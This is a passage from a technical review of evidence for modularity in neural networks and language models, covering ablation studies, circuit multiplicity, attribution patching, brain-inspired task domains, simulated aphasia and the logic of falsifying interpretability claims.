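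Ablation separated the groups much better. On Wikipedia text, removing set A from the larger model raised the loss on newlines by 7.50 nats, while removing the dual-response heads lowered it by 0.87 nats.

In a different task, the larger Mamba-2 model had to retrieve a fact from a text of 1,024 tokens. It succeeded in all 30 trials when intact and in none without set A. When Jiang and Zhang removed the same number of other heads, chosen for strong gate activity, it still succeeded in all 30. This is stronger evidence that set A is special for retrieval, although they don't report removing set B in this task.

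They suggest that different sets of channels can pass the same causal test when many channels share a gate, as in Mamba-2, and report that this problem doesn't appear in the older Mamba-1, where each channel has its own gate. The retrieval results fit this poorly, because removing either the specialised channels or the comparison channels in Mamba-1 reduced the number of successes from 30 to 0.

### Circuits that suffice alone

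Removing heads from Mamba-2 doesn't show whether the heads in either set could do the task alone. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether part of a network could do a task alone, using GPT-2, a small and much-studied language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name. They searched for a small set of connections, or circuit, that could do this with every other connection set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

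The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Each produced the right name every time, which refutes the claim that either is the only sufficient circuit.

It is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. Removing the first reduced accuracy to 46%, even though more than 90% of the second remained. The second circuit may need the 96 shared connections, or may work only when the rest of the network is silent. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal made the network fail the task, so the drop to 46% is not independent evidence. Béna and Goodman's weight masks raise a similar concern, since a search for a part that can do the task can succeed even in a random network.

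The same study shows that connections can help make a circuit sufficient even when the model performs well without any one of them. Three connections alone achieved 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network trained to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. Larger networks had more possible explanations, while networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer, perhaps because each task left less spare capacity for the others. It is hard to know how far either trend extends to language models.

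Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of a chosen group of neurons in three larger models, each with one to two billion parameters. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz replaced the activity of 12 neurons with their activity on the simpler question of who the main character is, and the models answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". Replacing the activity of random neurons never had this effect. Testing all 4,096 subsets showed that as few as four of the 12 neurons were enough to change the answer in one model.

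Across the three models, changing all 12 neurons switched the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the other 13. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff for a slight preference after seeing some of the results. A part may therefore seem less unique just because the answer is easy to change. Also, a subset that is enough to change the answer isn't necessarily enough to compute it.

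A network can depend on a part that doesn't carry the information a task seems to need. In an experiment on capital cities, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the right capital by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The model depended on the neurons' activity, but there was no evidence that this activity distinguished one capital from another.

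### How often the description of a circuit changes

The choice of method can also determine which part researchers find. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this for one model, GPT-2 small, on the same kind of name-completion task. Mahale pre-registered the analysis, took every setting from published software and varied seven choices:

- how to score each connection's importance
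- what to replace removed activity with
- how to alter the prompts that supply replacement values
- which metric to use to judge a circuit
- how strict a threshold to apply when choosing its size
- how to word the prompts
- which random seed to use to select them

After Mahale excluded a scoring method that crashed, 15,840 combinations of settings remained. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 combinations each gave a circuit, and just over half of these combinations shared one of the four metrics.

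A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file to explain its system under the EU's AI Act. The statement said whether the circuit was mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. A flip occurs when two combinations of settings give different statements. If *N* is the number of combinations and *n*ᵢ the number that give statement *i*, the flip rate is:

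F = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + … + n₉(n₉ − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

The flip rate was 0.73, out of a maximum of about 0.89 for nine possible statements. The most common statement, produced by 41% of the combinations, described a distributed circuit in early layers. The next, produced by 28%, described a sparse circuit in late layers. Standardising the metric reduced the flip rate only to 0.59, and standardising any other single choice reduced it by about 0.03 or less.

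However, much of the 0.73 comes from differences in size. Of the 7,561 circuits, 2,492 had 10 connections and 2,067 had 10,000. Even if a 10,000-connection circuit contains a 10-connection one, the two will usually get different statements, and their Jaccard index will be only 0.001. The median overlap of 0.04 between circuits is therefore not good evidence that they are rivals.

When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement, the flip rate fell to 0.27. Random circuits gave 0.38 under the same conditions, so the method does detect something about the model. But 0.27 is an average over very different cases. With the full statement, the flip rate was between 0.34 and 0.58 at every size up to 2,000 connections and zero at the two largest sizes, where every circuit got the same statement.

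The results refute the claim that, for this model and task, researchers will find the same part of the network whichever defensible settings they use. They don't show how often the choice of settings changes the answer for other models or tasks. Mahale had planned a second experiment on another small model but had not run it when the paper appeared.

### Several circuits and one mechanism

The circuits may differ only in their connections and all do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues found evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using a task that required models to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using words of different frequencies. Circuits found with rare words had different connections from those found with common words, but the connections specific to one frequency also helped with the others. In all but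 the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

As a positive control, they also trained small models on two rules and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. Their method detected the difference, so its failure to find one in the copying task is informative.

Mahale answers this objection by comparing which questions the circuits got right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong 60% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from their accuracies alone. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. But accuracy was as low as 51% at some sizes, about the rate expected from guessing between two names. Low agreement between circuits that can't do the task is weak evidence about whether the model has several mechanisms for it. Makou and colleagues'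 finding therefore remains a plausible account of circuits that work, though it comes from different models and mainly from one task.

Even if the mechanisms differ, more than one could be real. Biologists use the term degeneracy for structurally different elements that perform the same function. Chen and colleagues likewise regard their circuits as meaningful, and reject only the idea that any of them is *the* mechanism. The form of claim set out earlier, that part S serves task A more than task B, doesn't require every other part to be useless for task A. Set B's success in Mamba-2 therefore counts against calling set A "the module" for a behaviour, but not against the claim that set A contributes to it.

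Whether it matters that only one part passes the test depends on what researchers want to do. They can influence an ability through any part that affects it, but to remove the ability completely, they need to know that no other part can supply it.

Evidence against specialisation itself has to come from other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports such evidence from six tasks and five models. For circuits made of whole components, such as feed-forward blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit, so these circuits mattered but weren't specific to their tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, but much less consistent within each task.

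## Language and reasoning in large language models: several tests that agree

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for single tasks, but a module for language should serve many tasks that depend on language. Han and colleagues therefore used 46 tasks in four domains, with each domain based on a network of regions in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, for instance by asking for a verb that agrees with its subject. Twenty test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code). Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. For many of these tasks, nobody has scanned people's brains while they do them, so some of the assignments to domains are educated guesses.

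### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

Each task consists of minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two versions of a problem that differ in one detail and have different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Han and colleagues kept only the pairs where a model got both versions right, and only the tasks where it did so for at least 60% of the pairs. Guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time.

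A neuron helps a model choose "are" if its activation differs between "key" and "keys" and this difference affects the choice of verb. Testing every neuron separately would take more than a million runs for each sentence. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × g

The two z's are the neuron's activations on the two versions. The gradient, g, is how much the model's preference for the right answer over the other changes per unit of change in the activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.4. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8, which estimates how much preference for "are" the model would lose if researchers gave the neuron its value for "key". A neuron with an activation of 5 on both versions has an attribution of zero, however large its gradient.

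The estimate assumes that the effect is linear. If the preference stops falling once the activation reaches 2, the real loss is 0.4 rather than 0.8. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, say that a basic version of the method is often inaccurate. They average the gradient over several points between the two inputs, but say that even this is better at ranking connections than at measuring their effects. Han and colleagues mainly need the ranking, because they keep only the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

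A more serious limitation is that the method only finds neurons that distinguish the two versions. In PROST, a test of physical common sense, one version asks whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack, and the other asks which is harder. Both require the same knowledge, so a neuron that carries it could have the same activation in both and score zero, while a neuron that distinguishes "easier" from "harder" could score highly. Three of the four logic tasks have a similar problem, because one version asks which conclusion is right and the other asks which is wrong. The neurons found for these tasks may have little to do with physics or logic.

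### How much the tasks share

Han and colleagues compared the top neurons for every pair of tasks using the Jaccard index, which averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard index of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their members, so two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons if they are in the same domain and about 6% if they are in different domains.

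Random sets of this size would share 0.1%, so tasks in different domains share nearly 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the important neurons are concentrated in the middle and late layers, and random sets drawn from those layers would share more. Still, the domains clearly overlap, and even tasks in the same domain mostly depend on different neurons.

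Han and colleagues grouped the tasks using only their overlaps, to test whether the four domains would emerge without being built into the analysis. The adjusted Rand index between these groups and the domains was 0.78, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Because they set the algorithm to make four groups, this shows that the best division into four groups resembles the brain-based domains, but not that four is the natural number of groups.

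Some of the overlap within domains comes from near-duplicate tasks. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are variations on the same operations, with two or three numbers written as digits or words. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with words like "this" and "these". The overlap between arithmetic and computer code is more interesting because the two look quite different on the page. Han and colleagues report that arithmetic and code share substantially more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning do.

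Whether a model counts as modular also depends on whether mathematics and code are treated as one domain. In Salomone and colleagues' study, the code experts failed the selectivity rule because removing them harmed performance on mathematics. Han and colleagues put mathematics and code in one formal domain, so the same harm would count as evidence for modularity in their study.

### Ablating one task's neurons and testing another

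In the causal test, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did a second task, overwrote their values with those from the alternative version of the second task. Across 2,070 combinations of tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't. They never tested the neurons on the task used to find them, so overfitting to that task can't alone explain the result.

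| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss its neurons cause elsewhere | Loss it suffers from other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 | 3.7 |

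The result is clearest for language, which forms a double dissociation with the other domains taken together. It is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant in either direction (*p* = 0.07 and 0.15). The overall average loss of 25.9 points does not show this, because formal reasoning provides 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points.

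The losses from removing other domains' neurons also serve as a null baseline. This baseline is stricter than one based on removing random neurons, because all of these neurons matter to some task.

The size of the losses depends heavily on the replacement values. Inserting an activation from the alternative version can push the model towards the wrong answer as well as removing information. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also replaced each neuron's activation with its average, which removes the information without favouring the wrong answer.

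| Domain | Loss with values from the alternative version | Loss with average values |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points |

Setting the activations to zero gave similarly small losses, between 1.5 and 8.5 points. The modular pattern remains under both changes, but the claim that the model depends on these neurons is much weaker, especially for physical reasoning. Intervening on them is an effective way to push the model towards a wrong answer, but the model does nearly as well on other physical tasks without them.

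Selectivity also declines as more neurons are ablated. In the same model, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons lowered accuracy by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points elsewhere, while ablating the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The best evidence for separate systems therefore concerns only a small fraction of neurons, those ranked highest.

Han and colleagues illustrate the dissociation with a question about a rubber band left in a hot car. When they zeroed the top 5% of language neurons, the model's answer had correct physics but contained language errors such as "entangment". When they zeroed the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons, the answer was grammatical but wrong. However, this is only one question, and the average off-target effects were large at the 5% threshold.

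### The worst-affected domain

The off-target effects in the first table are averages over all the other domains, but Salomone and colleagues' rule limits the worst off-target effect to a third of the on-target effect. All four domains would pass if the rule were applied to the averages. Han and colleagues don't report how much targeting each domain harms each of the others, but their averages limit the possible values.

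The physical reasoning neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 4.14 points across 37 tasks in other domains, or about 153 points in total. Other domains' neurons barely lowered accuracy on language tasks, so nearly all of this loss must have fallen on the 29 formal and social tasks, at about 5.2 points per task. The limit is a third of 16.0, or 5.3 points, so physical reasoning can pass only if its neurons harmed formal and social reasoning almost equally.

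An equal split is unlikely. Formal tasks lost an average of only 1.9 points to neurons from the other three domains, and a loss of 5.2 points from physical reasoning neurons would account for more than 90% of that loss. If formal tasks lost less than 5.2 points to physical reasoning neurons, social tasks must have lost more, which would put physical reasoning over the limit.

Social reasoning is also close to its limit of 2.6 points (a third of 7.9), since ablating its neurons lowers accuracy on formal and physical tasks by about 2.4 points each. Physical and social reasoning can't both pass, because their combined damage to formal tasks would have to exceed the total drop in accuracy on those tasks. This assumes that ablating one domain's neurons doesn't improve another domain's average accuracy.

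Language and formal reasoning pass even in the worst case. If all the off-target harm from the language neurons had fallen on nine social tasks, the loss would be about 2 points per task, well below the limit of 6.8. For formal reasoning, the loss would be 8.7 points per task, against a limit of 10.7. The verdict therefore changes for at least one of the four domains. A rule based on the worst-affected task would be stricter still, but applying it would require the results for each pair of tasks.

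### GPT-2 and the wording of the prompts

The tasks in each domain share vocabulary. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social problems mention people and feelings. A model might therefore use similar neurons for tasks in the same domain because of their subject matter, without having a system for physical or social reasoning.

As a control, Han and colleagues ran the same overlap analysis on GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 got both versions of an item right 77% of the time for language, but only 3% for formal, 5% for physical and 9% for social reasoning. The reasoning scores are below chance because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions.

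In GPT-2, the overlap within domains was still 2.67 times the overlap between them, but mostly because of language. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was barely significant (*p* = 0.05). The three kinds of reasoning did not separate clearly. Since GPT-2 received the same prompts, this is good evidence that the prompts and the method don't automatically produce four domains.

But GPT-2 differs from the other models in more than reasoning ability. It has only 124 million parameters and no instruction tuning. Because it often fails to distinguish two versions, a method that depends on the difference between them has little to measure. GPT-2 is therefore a negative control for reasoning ability, but there is no independent evidence of whether it has modules. Han and colleagues call the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker than in the large models, but its Cohen's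 *d* was 0.37, about half the large models' lowest value of 0.68.

They also tested the role of wording, grouping the tasks by how similar their prompts were. One method compared the words in the prompts, and others used word or sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Sentence embeddings from the SBERT model came closest to recovering the domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for the neurons.

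In a regression by Han and colleagues, two tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than their similarity in meaning would predict. The coefficient for being in the same domain was between 0.38 and 0.47 with the three simpler measures of similarity, but only 0.14 with SBERT. Similarity in meaning may therefore account for much of the overlap, though not all of it.

These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. Attribution patching scored neurons at the last token before the answer, where late neurons may directly raise the probability of particular words. Most arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, and most emotion tasks have words for feelings. A neuron that raises the probability of numbers could help with many arithmetic tasks without doing any arithmetic. To rule this out, researchers could give tasks from different domains the same possible answers, such as "yes"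 and "no".

Format could also explain the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template in which two solved examples precede the question, and three social tasks also begin with two solved examples. If these three share more neurons with physical tasks than the other social tasks do, format probably contributes to the overlap. Han and colleagues could check this with their existing results.

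### How independent the results are

The overlap analysis, the clustering and the ablations all support the same four domains, but they share much of their method. The clustering uses the overlaps, so it adds no new measurements. Attribution patching and the main ablation use the same minimal pairs, neurons and replacement values, and attribution patching is designed to estimate the ablation's effect.

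The ablation result therefore follows partly from the overlap. If two tasks share 23% of their most important neurons, ablating the neurons for one also ablates many that matter to the other. The ablation confirms that the estimated effects are real and add up to a large change in behaviour, which was not guaranteed. But an experiment with different tasks and a different way of choosing neurons would support the overlap result more strongly.

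Replacing activations with averages or zeros is a more independent check, because attribution patching wasn't designed to predict those effects, though it still uses the same neurons and tasks. Repeating the analysis in six models from four families makes an accident of one model's training an unlikely explanation. Which tasks share neurons was fairly similar across the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. But every model did the same tasks, so a flaw in the templates or answers could affect all six.

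None of these tests is structural, and none examines what information the neurons carry. Their agreement supports the claim that a small set of neurons chosen for one language task affects other language tasks far more than it affects reasoning.

### Choosing neurons by their responses

The evidence beyond language was less clear when researchers chose neurons differently. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a method from neuroscience for finding language areas in the brain. They gave 18 models sentences and lists of non-words, and selected the units whose activity best distinguished the two. Ablating these units impaired language more than ablating the same number of others.

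EPFL's announcement of this work, *New preprint* (2025), reports that the researchers also found units that mirror the brain's networks for social tasks and demanding formal tasks. Han and colleagues describe the results beyond language as mixed. Both descriptions could be right if the units respond selectively but have little effect. Attribution patching partly avoids this problem because it uses a neuron's estimated effect as well as its response.

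Hanna and colleagues doubt even the language result. Language models contain a few outlier neurons with activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activity is likely to select these neurons, and setting them to zero can ruin a model's performance on almost any task. Comparing the selected units with random ones doesn't rule out outliers as the cause of the damage, because a random set would probably contain few of them.

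A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), adds a comparison with the least active units, but this doesn't solve the problem either, because those units are even less like the outliers. A fairer comparison would use other units with equally large activations. Checking whether the same ablation spares reasoning would also help, because damage from outliers should affect both language and reasoning. Han and colleagues' main ablation is less vulnerable to this objection because it replaces each neuron's activation with a value the neuron takes on a normal input.

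### Overlap and performance in circuits

Hanna and colleagues tested a broader division between formal language skills, such as grammar and word meaning, and functional skills, such as reasoning and knowledge of the world. They chose five main tasks of each kind and studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when they replaced activity elsewhere with values from an altered input. They measured this as faithfulness:

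F = (m_circuit − m_altered) / (m_intact − m_altered)

Suppose a model's preference for "are" over "is" is 0.8 when intact and −0.8 on the altered input. If the circuit alone achieves 0.6, its faithfulness is (0.6 + 0.8)/(0.8 + 0.8), or 0.875, and it passes.

The circuits for different tasks shared few connections. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks and 0.11 for pairs with one of each. There was little sign of a common set of connections for formal language. The circuits for arithmetic written only in symbols also shared some connections with those for formal tasks, so presenting reasoning problems in words does not fully explain the overlap.

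The results changed when Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 from one formal task to another and 0.14 from one functional task to another, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when circuits ran on tasks of the other type. Clustering the tasks by these scores put the formal tasks in their own group, and the separation was stronger for circuits made of components or neurons.

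Overlap counts every shared connection equally, while faithfulness gives more weight to connections that matter more for performance. Two circuits that share only a few important connections could therefore still do parts of each other's tasks. But a faithfulness of 0.11 means the circuit recovers only about a tenth of the other task's performance. This is evidence of some shared mechanisms, but not of a single system that can handle all formal language.

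The number of neurons selected could explain much of the difference from Han and colleagues' overlap result. Hanna and colleagues' neuron circuits contained around a quarter of the model. When Han and colleagues widened their selection from 0.05% to 5% of neurons, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them fell from 5.4 to 1.4. At a quarter of the model, the two overlaps might be almost equal. A small selection can identify the neurons that matter most to each domain, but a circuit that can do a task alone must be larger, and may include much that all tasks share. In Hanna and colleagues' main analysis, every circuit included all the model's feed-forward blocks.

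The choice of tasks matters too. Hanna and colleagues' functional tasks ranged from recalling capital cities to tracking which object is in which box, so there is little reason to expect them to form a single module. The circuits for three tasks about tracking people or objects overlapped more, with an average Jaccard index of 0.27. Han and colleagues divided reasoning into narrower domains with more tasks in each. Their models were also larger, and different kinds of reasoning might separate only as models get better at them. Running both analyses on the same models and tasks would distinguish these explanations.

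### Groups found from datasets and activity

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, found no match between a model's organisation and standard categories of human cognition. They pruned components of three versions of Llama to estimate which ones mattered to each dataset in a multiple-choice collection. They also identified the cognitive skills each dataset required, such as memory or social understanding, and used this to link skills to components.

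They then looked for tightly connected groups, called communities. Communities of components had different mixtures of skills, but the communities of skills did not match the human categories at any level of pruning. This may be partly because skills were linked to components only indirectly, through datasets. If a dataset requires both memory and social understanding, pruning can show that a component matters to the dataset, but not which skill depends on it. Han and colleagues' minimal pairs isolate a narrower difference, though not always the intended one.

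Bhandari and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) the community of components associated with a set of skills. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning the same number of random components, but it gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Fine-tuning every component worked best. This is evidence against targeting these communities in training. It is weaker evidence about which parts the original model used, because a network may be able to learn a skill in parts it didn't previously use for that skill.

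Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, seem to provide stronger support for separation. They recorded neurons' activity in three Qwen2.5 models on a varied set of texts, then sorted the neurons and texts into matching groups. Their algorithm moves neurons and texts between groups to maximise the neurons' average activity on their own group's texts, multiplied by a score that is higher when the groups are similar in size.

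However, the algorithm always puts each neuron in exactly one group, so the lack of overlap between groups can't be evidence that the model is modular. Yu and colleagues call this restriction a simplification and say that neurons may also take part in other functions.

The method can test how strongly neurons prefer their own group's texts. With five groups in the smallest model, a neuron's activity on those texts was about half a standard deviation above its average, and with 20 groups it was about one standard deviation above. Yu and colleagues found better groups, by their measure, than other clustering algorithms did, but this is evidence about the algorithms rather than the network. Running the method on shuffled activity would show how much grouping it finds when there is none. Even a strong preference would be only functional evidence.

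### Separating two language impairments

The domains in Han and colleagues' study are broad, so language could still contain smaller modules. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) examines this possibility by trying to reproduce two kinds of aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in ungrammatical fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense.

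The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. They trained a classifier on transcripts from patients and healthy speakers, and added examples of garbled text from damaged models. They then searched for attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier tokens) whose removal made the classifier label an answer as showing a chosen kind of aphasia. The search succeeded for Broca's aphasia in 15 of 22 combinations of model and task, and for Wernicke's aphasia in 17.

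The paper concludes that language functions occupy discrete circuits but are also densely entangled, and its evidence for entanglement is better. When the search found both a Broca-like and a Wernicke-like lesion for the same model and task, the two shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and about three times as many heads overall as chance would produce. If removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too.

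The evidence for discrete circuits fails when the lesioned models are given new prompts. Only 1 of 184 scored answers showed the intended kind of aphasia. The search had found heads that, when lesioned, produced a particular pattern in one answer. The lesions also lowered the probability of correct answers to questions about history and general facts, typically by more than half, so the damage extended beyond grammar and fluent speech.

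Adding a direction to the hidden state gave more lasting results than lesions did. The researchers averaged a model's hidden states while it read transcripts from one group of patients, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to the hidden state while the model wrote. According to the classifier, this produced the intended aphasia in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. The directions for the two disorders were similar, with median cosine similarities between 0.79 and 0.90, but each had a smaller component that the other didn't share. Grammar and coherence may therefore be easier to separate as directions than as sets of heads, as in the recurrent networks whose single neurons looked unspecialised. As with patching a dormant direction, though, the result doesn't establish that the model normally relies on two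 modules.

The large overlap between the lesions fits Han and colleagues' account, which puts both grammar and word meaning in the language domain and predicts that they share neurons. The damage to factual knowledge is harder to reconcile with their result, since their language neurons had almost no effect on reasoning. But an attention head is a much larger part than a neuron, and Han and colleagues didn't ablate any heads. Applying their minimal pairs to heads would show whether the separation between language and reasoning depends on the size of the part.

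## What each kind of test can refute

A failed test seldom forces researchers to give up a claim of modularity. Most of the expert families in Command A+ failed, for example, but the choice of families, the texts or the threshold could have caused this even if the model had modules. The better researchers can rule out such explanations, the more a failure counts against the claim.

### Popper's asymmetry and Duhem's difficulty

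If a claim H implies an observation O and O doesn't occur, H is false. But H may still be false when O does occur, because other claims may also imply O. Evidence can therefore refute a general claim but never prove it, and Popper based his account of science on this asymmetry. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks, and counts an explanation of how a network works as valid only if it makes predictions that could fail.

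In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem described a difficulty with refutation. A claim rarely implies an observation by itself, and usually does so only together with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work. If a claim H and an assumption A together imply an observation O, and O doesn't occur, then at least one of H and A is false, but logic doesn't determine which.

In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos called for falsifiable research, mainly in response to claims that made no testable predictions. Lee and colleagues think that research using interventions now does better, but describe three remaining problems. Changing one part of a network often affects several behaviours, the same change works on some inputs but not on similar ones, and several different parts can seem to control the same behaviour. These problems make it hard to say in advance what would count as a failure.

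The table applies Duhem's point to the claim that part S is a module for task A rather than task B.

| Test | Prediction if S is a module | Result against the claim | Assumption that could be at fault | Check on the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | S has stronger connections inside it than to the rest | S is no more separate than groups in shuffled copies of the network | The module is a group of neurons, not a subspace | Look for directions as well as neurons |
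| Functional | S responds more, or receives more tokens, on A than on B | S responds equally on both | The size of the response reflects what S contributes | Measure what S adds to later layers on each task |
| Representational | S carries the information that A needs and little of what B needs | A probe reads both equally well, or does no better than on an untrained network | The two kinds of information vary independently in the data | Use inputs that separate them |
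| Causal | Removing S harms A more than B | The harm to A is no greater than the harm to B, or than the harm from removing comparable parts | No other part makes up for the loss, and the replacement values remove only what S contributes | Search for backups, and repeat with other replacement values |

A researcher can legitimately blame an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction if they then test that assumption. An explanation that makes no new prediction could be used to defend any claim against any result.

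### A failed ablation and its possible backups

Suppose a researcher removes S and the network does task A as well as before. Either S doesn't matter to A, or another part compensated for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found such compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time while the model completed statements of fact. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's preferred answer than before.

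Late feed-forward layers changed too. They normally lower the score of the preferred answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a layer that directly added 3 points to the answer's score would then lower the final score by only about 0.9. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a weak effect as proof that a part is unimportant. They note that Leavitt and Morcos had suggested ablation as a gold standard of evidence.

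An ablation that shows no clear harm is weaker evidence that S doesn't matter when a backup is more likely to have hidden the harm. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that S matters, and that if it doesn't, the ablation will show no clear harm 95% of the time. If backups would hide the harm in 10% of cases where a part matters, finding no clear harm lowers that chance to about 10% (0.1/1.05). If backups would hide it in 60% of cases, the same result lowers the chance only to about 39% (0.6/1.55).

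Researchers can also look for backup components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for GPT-2 small's name-completion task. Three attention heads help write the right name, and eight others are documented backups. Normally the right name's score exceeds the wrong name's by 2.57. Removing the three main heads changed this margin by only 0.28, but removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

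No measurement of single heads in the intact model can reliably find such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect as a head that does nothing. They therefore measured the effect of ablating every other head twice, first with the three main heads present and then with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew:

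growth = (effect with S removed) − (effect with S present)

This ranking scored 0.941 at picking out the documented backups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best ranking based only on the intact model scored 0.665.

Some head will always show the most growth, so the search needs its own comparison. Gong and colleagues chose, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the main heads in the damage caused by removing them, their effect on the output and their depth in the network. Removing these sets instead of the main heads gave an average score of 0.40, so the documented backups respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general. The margin fell sharply when Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and kept the outputs of the heads their method had selected at their normal values.

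A researcher who claims that a backup compensated for the loss of S therefore makes predictions that could fail. Some other part should become more important to task A after S is removed, and freezing or removing that part should then cause the harm that removing S alone did not. If a thorough search finds no such part, the backup explanation is much weaker.

If the network does task A perfectly without S, then it doesn't need S for A, even if that is because a real backup takes over. But S may still contribute to A when the network is intact.

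### Overwriting a part instead of deleting it

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which overwriting a part reveals a contribution that deletion hides. Two internal parts both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Deleting one part by setting it to 0 never changes the output, because the other part still copies the input. But if the input is 0, overwriting one part with 1 changes the output to 1.

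But if the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the output changes from 0 to 1, so A does influence the output. A also varies with the input during normal processing, so it passes the check that exposed the dormant direction in the section on recurrent networks. If deleting a part doesn't change the output, it is therefore worth overwriting the part with its value from a different input before concluding that it plays no role.

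Overwriting can produce a state in which A is 1 and B is 0, which never occurs in the intact network because A and B always agree there. In a large model, such a combination could itself impair performance, as replacing activity with zeros can.

### False effects from replacement values

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to measure how far a replacement value departs from normal. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. Let *a* be a neuron's activation on one statement, *a*′ its activation on the partner statement, and *m* the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with the value *v* gives a dose of

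λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/(*a*′ − *a*)

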